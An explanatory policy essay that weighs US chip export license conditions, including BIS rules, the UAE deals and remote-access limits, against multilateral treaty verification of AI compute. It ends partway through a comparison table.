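# US chip export conditions as a substitute for multilateral AI verification

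## How an export license becomes a monitoring arrangement

American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the chips that train and run the largest AI models. Exporting many of these chips requires the US government's permission, which has often come with conditions. A foreign data center may have to screen its own customers, keep inventories, report to the US government or admit American inspectors. These requirements are called supplier conditions, and a buyer must meet them to receive controlled chips or to keep receiving them. The best-known case is the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

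Several researchers have proposed treaties that would limit or supervise the training of very capable AI models. Any such treaty would need a way to check that its members comply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes these proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. US chip export conditions, by contrast, already exist and apply inside data centers in other countries. Whether they could be used to verify compliance with such a treaty depends on export law, which is the basis for nearly everything the United States can demand of a foreign data center.

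### The license and its conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive goods and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS introduced its controls on advanced computing chips on October 7, 2022, and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An "advanced AI chip" here means a processor powerful enough to fall under those controls.

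An exporter applies for a license for a specific transaction, naming the goods, the recipients and the intended use. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the chapter of the EAR on licensing, officials weigh the reliability of each party and any intelligence they hold. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application. The process has a 90-day limit, but time spent on certain steps may not count toward it, and two of these steps already look like monitoring. One is the pre-license check, in which the government tries to establish that the recipient is real and reliable. If the recipient or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account. The other is the government assurance, a promise from the buyer's government to the United States about how the chips will be protected and used. The State Department can request one when BIS would otherwise reject the application.

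A BIS license covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, up to a fixed quantity and value. Conditions can narrow it further or add duties. The exporter must send each condition in writing to the party it concerns and, if the license requires it, get a written acknowledgment back. A data center operator in Abu Dhabi that never applied for a license may therefore have to report to BIS. Breaking a condition violates the EAR and can lead to administrative or criminal penalties, as BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014) explains. In 2014, BIS stopped writing "no resale" into most licenses, reasoning that resale is already unauthorized unless the applicant asked for it.

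In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, where it had previously presumed denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions for this review. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The exporter must certify that the buyer will screen its own customers to keep unauthorized users off the chips. In its application, the exporter must also list the buyer's remote users who are in China or seven other named places, or whose parent companies are.

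An export license generally lasts four years, and BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it without notice. That threat is strong while a buyer is waiting for deliveries but weaker once the chips have arrived. The license's conditions can also lapse without any violation. If BIS later allows the same goods to be exported without a license, or under a license exception, the old conditions no longer bind the exporter or the foreign buyer, though the EAR still govern what happens to the goods afterward.

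### Why the rules follow a chip abroad

Unlike most countries, the United States continues to control products after they have been exported and sold. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, US-origin goods stay subject to the regulations wherever they are. Most of Nvidia's best chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule based on origin alone would not cover them. The foreign direct product rule covers an advanced chip made abroad if the chip is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the essential equipment in the plant that made it is such a product. For these chips, the rule applies to destinations worldwide.

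Two definitions extend control past the first sale. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within the same country, so a chip can need new authorization even if it stays in the same rack. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) cite the government's summary of these rules, "the law follows the goods."

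However, it is easier for the US to claim legal authority over chips abroad than to see what happens to them. The statute behind the EAR lets Commerce Department officials make checks abroad, both before a license is granted and after a shipment, but they must respect the host country's laws as far as possible. Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does with its chips unless it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them, although it may not deliberately avoid finding out. A foreign reseller is liable, but Avellar and Grunewald think that tracing chips through foreign companies may be impractical unless the governments concerned agree to cooperate. Ansari, a computer scientist, says that export controls depend on someone being able to confirm who is using the chips and for what after the sale, but provide no way to do so. Supplier conditions are an attempt to provide one by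 requiring the buyer to accept monitoring in exchange for the chips.

### How the rules measure a chip

BIS needs a number to decide which chips and quantities it controls. The main one is total processing performance (TPP), which a technical note in the control list defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is why the TPP formula includes a factor of two. Bit length is the size of the numbers. The most powerful version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 495 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

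TPP adds up across chips, so BIS can set limits for whole buildings. For instance, the remote access rule of November 2026 has a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP measures only capacity, so a data center forecasting the weather could have the same TPP as one training a weapons model.

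### One data center, four terms

Suppose a company called Harbor Compute builds a data center in a country friendly to the United States. It receives 1,000 H100s under an export license after saying it will use them to run medical software for local hospitals. Harbor is the end user, meaning the party that finally holds or uses the chips, and running the medical software is the end use.

Suppose Harbor quietly sells 200 chips to a broker across the border. This is diversion, the movement of chips to a place, person or purpose that the license or rule does not allow. It would also be diversion if Harbor kept every chip but turned half the building over to the army, though an inspector counting serial numbers would find nothing missing.

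Or suppose an AI company in Shanghai rents 800 of the chips over the internet. This is called remote access, the use of chips over a network without possessing them. Harbor still owns the chips and none have moved, but the Shanghai company can train a model much as if they were on its own premises. When BIS released the November 2026 rule, it said the purpose was to stop such arrangements from getting around the limits on physical shipments (BIS 2026).

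If Harbor is a subsidiary of a Chinese firm, that alone means the sale needs a license, wherever the building is. BIS (2026) reminded exporters of this in guidance dated May 31.

Avellar and Grunewald sort the checks that could catch Harbor by what they establish: where the chips are, who the user is, and what the chips are doing. Location checks can use site visits, video inspections or technical location verification, such as timing a chip's response to a signal from a known server. User checks rely largely on company records. Checking what the chips are doing is hardest, and they offer two methods for it. Comparing the declared use with the customer's line of business is rated low in effectiveness, and auditing how much computing power a cloud company has allotted to each customer is rated medium.

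### Two ways of checking

In hub-and-spoke verification, one supplier state monitors each buyer separately, and the buyers monitor neither the supplier nor one another. US chip export conditions work this way. The United States writes the terms, can offer different ones to different buyers, keeps the findings, and decides whether a breach has occurred and what the penalty should be. An Emirati official has no right to learn what BIS found in Riyadh or to inspect a data center in Texas. Handing the inspections to private auditors, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, would save BIS staff time but keep the same structure, because BIS would accredit the auditors.

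In multilateral verification, several states or an international body check a shared commitment under rules that apply to all parties. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for example, visit declared chemical plants in the United States as they do in other member countries. The EAR leave some room for other governments, since BIS can pause a license application for multilateral review where an existing regime requires it. But that review happens before the sale, and the United States still decides whether to grant the license.

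The two forms also tend to check different things. A license condition covers particular chips and a particular buyer's promises about them. A treaty on AI might require checking whether any member had trained a model above an agreed size. That would involve chips that never needed a US export license, including Chinese-made chips and chips inside the United States. But multilateral verification is short of tools. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and finds that the least developed are those a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters of the calculations a chip performs. Hub-and-spoke checking can start with paperwork and site visits, and the buyer has a reason to cooperate because it wants more chips.

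### Five tests for a substitute

To stand in for multilateral verification, supplier conditions would have to do five things.

1. They would have to detect breaches, including careful ones by a buyer whose own government is helping to hide them.
2. They would have to last. A commitment about AI might run for decades, and the checking could not stop because a license expired or a new administration preferred to sell more chips.
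3. They would have to bind the states that matter, meaning those able to build the most capable AI systems. China is one of these. So is the United States.
4. Buyers would have to accept them, and go on accepting them if another supplier offered chips on easier terms.
5. They would have to produce findings that others trust. If Washington announces that a data center in Abu Dhabi is clean, Beijing needs some reason to believe it.

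A new international body would probably fail one or two of these in its early years, so a failure by the US conditions does not settle the matter without a look at the alternative. The sections that follow apply the five tests to the conditions as the United States has written and used them. These are the rules and deals that come up most often:

- April 2024: Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati AI company G42, with a binding security agreement, as Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, recounts.
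- October 2024: BIS opened its validated end user program, which approves buyers in advance, to data centers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*.
- January 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, laid out worldwide chip licensing that BIS declined to enforce from May.
- May 2025: The United States and the UAE announced a 10-square-mile AI campus, for which G42 would pay, according to Chavez.
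- November 2025: The Commerce Department approved exports of advanced AI chips to G42 and to the Saudi company Humain.
- July 2026: BIS allowed the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a license.
- November 2026: BIS began to require licenses for chips in data centers that give Chinese companies significant remote access, as Morrison Foerster reported.

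## The case for relying on supplier conditions

Many officials, companies and analysts defend supplier conditions, but hardly any say outright that the conditions could replace a treaty. Most make smaller claims, such as that the conditions keep American chips away from China or that one deal could serve as a model for the next. The case for full substitution is therefore partly a reconstruction from arguments made for narrower purposes.

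### Who argues for what

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has come closest to arguing for full substitution. He told the assembled governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He offered them American technology instead, and hoped that adopting it would become an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy". The White House does not want transnational organizations to write global standards that Russia and China could shape, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

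Kratsios did not mention verification or chip conditions in New Delhi. He said of data centers built by American companies, "They build it; it's yours," which is in tension with American monitoring of those buildings.

Other officials have supported monitoring chip buyers. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that G42's plan to track its chips and users was "a pilot for a potential model" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). The Commerce Department had already made its chip approvals for G42 and Humain depend on security and reporting requirements, and its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says that BIS will monitor compliance on an ongoing basis. A government that rejects international bodies but monitors its own buyers is already, in a sense, substituting supplier conditions for multilateral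 verification. Still, Helberg was talking about keeping unauthorized users off American chips, and did not suggest that the same checks could verify a limit on training AI models.

Officials under President Biden made only the smaller claim. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo traveled to the UAE twice to discuss security arrangements (Deccan Herald, *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*). She warned that in emerging technology "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp" (Axios, 2024, *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf*). Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed Microsoft's investment in G42 because it pushed out the Chinese supplier Huawei (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*). The administration also pursued international cooperation. It helped form an international network of government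 AI safety institutes, which Haydn Belfield treats as a possible foundation for an international AI agency (2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

The strongest praise comes from companies and Emirati officials, who stand to sell or obtain chips. Microsoft says it received its export licenses largely because of its work to meet the US government's security conditions. G42 describes its tracking plan as the basis for "a scalable model for trusted AI collaboration". The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the partnership the "gold standard" for global AI cooperation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the AI Diffusion Rule partly because it would let the United States set the standards for future AI technology. That rule covered chip licensing worldwide, whereas G42 and the embassy were promoting a deal with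 one country.

Independent analysts add more caveats. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, is among the more enthusiastic. He wrote in *China, the US, and the battle for Middle Eastern technology* (2024) that the Microsoft deal offered a new model for protecting American technology while accommodating a partner's ambitions. Chavez thinks the Gulf deals could become prototypes for later American partnerships, but only if Washington formalizes its oversight and fits the separate deals into one framework.

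### Few sellers and many buyers

The case for relying on supplier conditions begins with US leverage. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sets out the theory that foreign governments want the best chips badly enough to accept procedures to get them. The United States can therefore sell computing power "with strings attached", using license conditions to obtain commitments on cybersecurity and responsible AI development. According to the paper, the Biden administration's decisions rested on this assumption.

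Computing hardware suits this strategy better than the other inputs to an AI model, for three reasons that Ansari lists. Large training runs need buildings and electricity, which outsiders can detect. A supplier can refuse to sell a chip, whereas software and data are easy to copy. And officials can measure computing power and write the numbers into a rule.

The chip supply chain is also unusually narrow. According to Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, each of the dual-use goods that the main nuclear exporting countries control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and all five governments have reasons to stay on good terms with one another. Belfield estimates that a registry of advanced chips could start with reports from six companies, including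 Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

Leverage also depends on what else a buyer could get. In a text published by the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, David Feith argues that China's best AI chips are much less capable than America's and are falling further behind. If that is right, a buyer who rejects the American terms has to accept a worse data center. The CSIS researchers similarly say that China cannot match the whole American package of chips, models and cloud services at scale.

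### Why a buyer would comply

Signing the conditions is one thing and keeping to them is another. Suppose a buyer would gain G from diverting chips, faces a probability p of getting caught, and values its future deliveries at V. If getting caught would end those deliveries and bring no other penalty, the buyer does better by complying as long as

pV > G

A buyer that would lose $10 billion worth of future chips if caught cheating, and has an even chance of getting caught, would need to gain more than $5 billion to make cheating worthwhile. If the chance of getting caught fell to 5 percent, a gain of more than $500 million would be enough.

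Advocates argue that both V and p are high. On V, Belfield points out that the most advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them outdated within a few years or even months. A country that wants to stay at the frontier must keep buying from the supplier. Chips therefore give the supplier more leverage than, say, a power station, which the buyer can run for decades after delivery.

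David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, was the advocate most confident that exported chips would not be smuggled. *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025) quotes him describing server racks that are eight feet tall, weigh two tons and "don't walk out doors". A month later, *Do we have to alienate everybody?* (Combs, 2025) reported him saying that inspectors could easily keep track of servers in data centers and that the Gulf states would honor their security agreement. His argument does not address remote access.

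American officials have at times openly tied chip access to security conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped most countries' imports at 50,000 advanced chips for buyers without special approval. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's could have doubled that cap to 100,000, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the State Department, after a meeting with Emirati officials in March 2026, spoke of continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

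Some evidence suggests that buyers respond to supplier conditions. A G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though much of it had already lost value. The researchers judged that the American strategy had worked in the UAE "for now", but advised caution about the country's larger plans.

It is less clear that Washington rewards compliance itself. When the United States relaxed its export rules for the UAE in July 2026, UAE Perspectives' *Ambassador Al Otaiba on the UAE's Landmark US Export Control Upgrade* (2026) presented the decision as recognition of the country's record of protecting sensitive technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* instead cites the UAE's status as a major defense partner and its support for American security interests,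 including a military operation.

### No treaty to ratify

A treaty on AI would need agreement among its parties and, in the United States, the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The Commerce Department can attach a condition to an export license without either. It can also change the terms of later licenses when the chips or the risks change.

The UAE agreement shows how quickly supplier conditions can be put in place. The US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* gave the two governments 30 days to set up a working group to carry out their commitments and monitor progress. They announced the framework in May 2025, the department approved chips for G42 six months later, and the first batch had arrived by May 2026. By comparison, Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, was founded in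 1957 but didn't get its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

American conditions also avoid a dispute over who may inspect whom. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry, fearing for its trade secrets, lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Belfield recounts both episodes as warnings for an international AI agency. Under supplier conditions, no foreign inspector enters an American data center, so neither the Senate nor the AI companies have that reason to object. The conditions can be put in place quickly partly because they require nothing of the United States in return.

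The supplier can also punish a breach quickly. An international body that catches a member cheating usually has to persuade other members to act, and some of them may be the cheater's allies. BIS can block the next shipment on its own. This may be the best argument for supplier conditions for someone who thinks treaties fail mainly because enforcement is weak.

### Counting the links

The case also assumes that most countries host little computing power, so agreements with a few large buyers would cover most US chip exports. Order sizes make this plausible. According to the White House, the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were for no more than about 1,700 advanced chips, many of them for universities and hospitals. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed those orders without a license. The Commerce Department's approval for G42 covered the equivalent of up to 35,000 chips, more than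 20 times as many, and of a newer and faster type. BIS could therefore ignore most customers and concentrate on a few large ones.

Few countries could host the largest AI training runs if frontier AI keeps getting more expensive. Belfield expects that by 2030 these runs could use 5 gigawatts of power, roughly the demand of a city of a million people, and require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that nondemocratic countries with money and spare energy want to build data centers at this scale. On this view, Washington should settle terms with these buyers first.

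A single hub also needs far fewer relationships than mutual checking does. If each of n states checks every other, each has n − 1 partners. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

If one state acts as a hub and checks each of the others, a group of n states needs n − 1 links. Twenty states would need 19 links with a hub, compared with 190 if every pair checked each other. The gap widens as more states join, since a twenty-first state would add one link to the hub but 20 to mutual checking. Each link might need its own access rules, confidentiality terms and trained inspectors, so having fewer links would save work.

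However, counting links leaves out what each state learns. In each of the 190 pairs, the states check each other, which gives 380 flows of information. The 19 links to a hub carry information only from the buyers to the United States. To know as much as they would under mutual checking, the buyers would have to trust Washington's account of one another and of the United States itself.

The arithmetic also does not show that the hub should be a country. An international agency serving the same 20 states would need 20 links, one more than the American arrangement, because it would inspect the United States too. It could also report its findings to every member. The advocates' best reply is that the United States already has export officials and chips to withhold, whereas a new agency would start without either.

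### Chip controls as a non-proliferation regime

Belfield offers the most developed account of how export controls could grow into something like a treaty system. In a September 2024 text, he describes the chip controls of October 2022 as the "beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". The comparison is with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply to it there. In both cases, a few suppliers control a scarce physical input and can refuse to sell it to countries that will not accept checks.

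The chip regime is de facto, since no treaty created it. The United States began it largely alone, and some allies joined later. Belfield argues that once such a regime exists, even countries that disliked it have a reason to take part, because they want to keep buying chips. He also expects suppliers to defend it out of self-interest, because a country with strict rules for its own AI companies would not want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that undercuts them, much as governments resent tax havens.

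This account assumes that AI progress will continue to depend on ever larger amounts of computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if companies learned to train models across many scattered data centers. He also expects buyers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their access, as many countries have resented the NPT's division between those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not.

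Belfield does not think the chip controls are enough by themselves. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which supplier countries would still withhold large quantities of advanced chips, but would do so based on whether a country had met an international AI agency's safeguards.

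## The case for multilateral verification, and for using supplier conditions to prepare it

Belfield's plan builds on export controls, while other researchers start with the treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the US and Chinese governments could each verify that the other was following an agreement on AI. Inspecting a data center in Abu Dhabi would do little to help either government do this. One could conclude that only a system the parties share could verify such an agreement, or, more modestly, that the inspections in Abu Dhabi would be good practice for a shared system.

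### A judge with something to sell

The United States earns money from chip sales, wants allies in the Gulf, and judges whether Gulf buyers have kept their promises. When BIS relaxed its rules for the UAE in July 2026, outsiders couldn't tell how much the decision depended on the country's record with chips and how much on its military support.

Outsiders also see little of the evidence. Avellar and Grunewald note that exporters file details of their shipments with the US government, which keeps those details from the public for commercial and national-security reasons. A rival state may therefore see only the US government's conclusion.

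How much is a bare verdict worth? Suppose Beijing thinks there is a probability c that a Gulf data center is breaking an agreed limit, and Washington then reports that the site is clean. Let q be the probability that Washington would say so even if the site were cheating, either because inspectors missed the breach or because officials kept quiet about it. If an honest site always gets a clean report, the probability of cheating that Beijing should still assign is

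cq / (cq + 1 − c)

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a breach, and an inspection then reports none. If the chance that a breach would go unreported (q) is 10 percent, Beijing's estimate falls to about 9 percent. If q is 90 percent, the estimate falls only to 47 percent, and Beijing has learned almost nothing from the inspection. Better inspectors would miss fewer breaches, but they would not make officials any more likely to report the findings.

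Beijing's estimate of q should depend on the kind of breach. Washington has a strong interest in knowing whether an Emirati company is passing chips to China, so other governments might well believe a US report on that. Washington has less reason to announce that an ally, or an American company renting space in the ally's data center, has trained a model above an agreed limit. A treaty on AI would mostly concern this second kind of breach.

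### Why the checks would have to run both ways

If a state restrains its AI companies and a rival does not, it may fall behind and still face the dangers it was trying to avoid, since a model built carelessly elsewhere can do harm across borders. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think states may therefore refuse to limit AI unless they can verify one another's compliance. Supplier conditions leave American data centers closed to foreign inspectors, so they cannot give China the assurance it would want in return for limiting its own AI.

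*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on AI far smarter than humans. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that counts and monitors AI chips. The drafters doubt that voluntary declarations would work, because each country would assume that the other was hiding chips. The treaty would therefore give both countries the means to verify compliance to their own satisfaction, including a role for their own intelligence agencies alongside the treaty's inspectors.

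This draft keeps export controls, mainly for use against countries that stay outside the treaty. The coalition would use them to protect the treaty, whereas the United States now uses chip controls without one.

Rivals have accepted mutual inspection before. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper about coordinating technology to cool the planet, points to the Treaty on Open Skies, which let its members fly over one another's territory at short notice. Rivals used the treaty to inspect one another's sensitive activities for nearly two decades, and it grew out of arms control between two powers into a system with many members. It is a mixed precedent, though, since the United States left in 2020 and Russia followed a year later.

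In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for discussing incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Neither president could use conditions on chip sales to the Gulf to check whether the other was keeping that promise.

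Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that multilateral verification might not be needed. If strong export controls and very tight security around AI models preserved the American lead, Washington could control the most advanced AI through domestic regulation, at least in the short term. It would then have no agreement with Beijing to verify and little need for Beijing's trust. The argument for a shared system therefore assumes either that the lead will not hold or that the United States will want limits that bind others too.

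### What a treaty would check

Baker and colleagues adapted their plan from one that the IAEA uses for nuclear material. Companies would declare their large collections of AI chips and what they do with them, and a verifier would check that the declarations were true and complete. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips working for months. The verifier would have to establish four things:

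1. The declared training runs, and the declared uses of finished models, happened as described.
2. They followed the rules, for instance because the model passed a required safety test.
3. The declared data centers did no other large jobs on the side.
4. Nobody had a hidden data center, or a large number of chips scattered across small ones.

A cheater will choose whichever check is easiest to get past. If three of these checks each catch 90 percent of violations and the fourth catches only 20 percent, the whole system catches about 20 percent. An American official counting serial numbers at Harbor Compute, the imaginary data center from the first section, would help with the fourth check, but only for Harbor's 1,000 chips.

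**Chip stocks and locations.** Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for suspicious buildings, since few companies make the chips and developers are learning to spread training across many sites. This would not cover chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, concludes that a treaty is most likely to fail at finding hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

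Satellites can reliably spot a data center that draws 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites are harder to identify, since the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. If the owner is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. An H100 running at half its peak speed on 16-bit numbers performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run at the 10²⁴ limit would take roughly 560,000 chip-hours. That would take 16 chips about four years, while a monitored site with 10,000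 chips could do it in under two and a half days.

Inspectors at that larger site would have to show that the chips had been used for other work. The operator would keep a log of every job, and the verifier would rerun a sample of them on a computer that both sides trusted. If the verified jobs left too few chip-hours for a banned run, the site would pass. For a 10,000-chip site over a 30-day month, inspectors would have to account for more than 92 percent of the available chip-hours.

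The limits would also need constant revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train today would take about 1,100 in two years, and satellites could easily miss the building that housed them.

A finished model can run in several countries at once. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI models in use, finds that cooperating governments could monitor this cross-border use, but that no single regulator could see it. This gives governments a reason to share information even if none of them distrusts the United States.

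Checking what a model is able to do is harder still. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of an agreement that might require a model to score below some level on tests of AI research ability. Such tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and researchers have no way yet to set an upper limit on what a model can do. An international inspector would face the same problem as BIS.

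### Six layers of evidence

Since any one method might fail, Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", each of which could in principle carry out all four checks. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. If three independent layers each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it about 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³).

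The layer inside the chips gives the fullest view of what they are doing, but it requires trusting the company that made them. In the usual designs, a chip runs only the basic software that its vendor has approved, so China would be relying on an American company to report on American data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might approve this software instead of the vendor, and that engineers should develop designs that anyone can examine. Both sides would also vet the network taps.

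Treaty inspectors might disclose as little as BIS does. AI companies would not show a rival their models or code, so Baker and colleagues propose small, secure computing clusters that both sides could inspect. The clusters would process detailed records and output little more than a pass or a fail. But the rival would have examined the cluster that produced the result. That would make it harder for one government to suppress a bad result, which would lower q in the earlier formula.

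Most of the equipment for verification isn't ready. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart reply that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so in the near term a shared system would put Chinese or international inspectors inside American data centers. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the political will for it does not exist.

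Enforcement would remain a weak point. The IAEA works by its members' consent and has no authority to enforce its findings on its own, and Ansari expects the same of any equivalent for AI.

### Export enforcement as a testing ground

Avellar and Grunewald wrote their guide to help BIS catch smugglers, and chose ten methods that could be in use within about a year. They also argue that export controls are a chance to test methods that broader AI agreements may one day need. Their position is the easiest of the three to act on now, because the United States would have better export enforcement even if no treaty ever came.

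Some of the work would carry over to a treaty. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to build a central registry of chips and their owners, and a treaty would need one to establish who owns which chips at the start. Diverted chips are hard to trace or recover, so enforcement today would also leave treaty inspectors with fewer hidden chips to look for later. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

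Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls could also keep AI chips in fewer countries, which would reduce the number of governments whose participation in a treaty is crucial.

The test would be narrow, however. Avellar and Grunewald give only three of the ten methods their top rating for effectiveness. All three establish where chips are, but verifying a limit on training would require knowing what the chips compute. They also concede that most of their methods depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chips' owner, who could falsify documents.

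The opponents would also be different. Avellar and Grunewald consider well-funded buyers with links to a state, as well as shell companies and brokers, while Scher and Thiergart assume that a government itself is running the deception. Checking a customer against the company registry may expose a broker, but it is little use against the government that keeps the registry. Avellar and Grunewald also want inspections to be one part of a wider system, citing Iraq, where the IAEA's reliance on routine inspections of facilities contributed to its failure to find a secret nuclear weapons program.

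Nvidia is developing software that estimates where its chips are. The software's best-known use would be to keep those chips out of China, so it would also be politically awkward to offer Beijing later as neutral treaty equipment. Chinese engineers would at least want to take it apart first, and might insist on building their own. The case for using export conditions as a testing ground is stronger for know-how, such as how cheaters fool inspectors, than for particular devices.

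### Putting export controls under a multilateral body

Testing verification methods would not by itself give other states a say. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to give them one while keeping national export agencies. The paper's larger aim is a "Pause Button", a set of controls that could stop dangerously large training runs anywhere.

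A council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations would decide which chips to control, sort buyers into classes, and set how many chips each class could have. National agencies would still issue the licenses and punish violations. The model is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of sensitive goods and then control exports under their own laws. Council members would also share information about suspicious requests and refused licenses.

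Harbor Compute's paperwork might look much the same. BIS would still license the 1,000 chips, but Washington would no longer choose the threshold and the buyer class alone. If BIS refused the sale, other suppliers would hear about it before Harbor approached them.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would extend the checks to suppliers. Chipmakers would report their production and sales to an international registry, and outside auditors would visit large data centers and AI laboratories. These measures would do more for reciprocity than the plan's export council, because a council that only coordinated sales would still judge only the buyers, even if several countries did the judging instead of one.

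Which institution hosts a multilateral verification body would also matter. China belongs to the United Nations but not to the G7, the OECD or the Wassenaar Arrangement. A council of American allies might reassure Japan or the Netherlands about a sale to the UAE without reassuring China. Wassenaar's rules are also not binding on its members. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider such arrangements useful for early coordination but think voluntary measures will not suffice for the most advanced AI.

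### Where the three positions part

Everyone discussed here wants data centers inspected. They disagree most sharply over whether the inspections must include American data centers and who has to believe the results.

| Test | Supplier conditions can replace a treaty | Only a shared system will do | Supplier conditions can prepare for a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting breaches | Servers in large data centers are easy to track, and a few big buyers hold most exported chips. | Inspectors must also find hidden chips and banned training runs, even when a government is hiding them. | Export enforcement can improve the methods for locating chips. Checking what they compute needs separate work. |
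| Lasting | Buyers keep needing new chips, so the United States keeps its leverage. | Shared obligations should not depend on one country's sales policy, though members can still leave. | The conditions need to last only until a treaty replaces them. |
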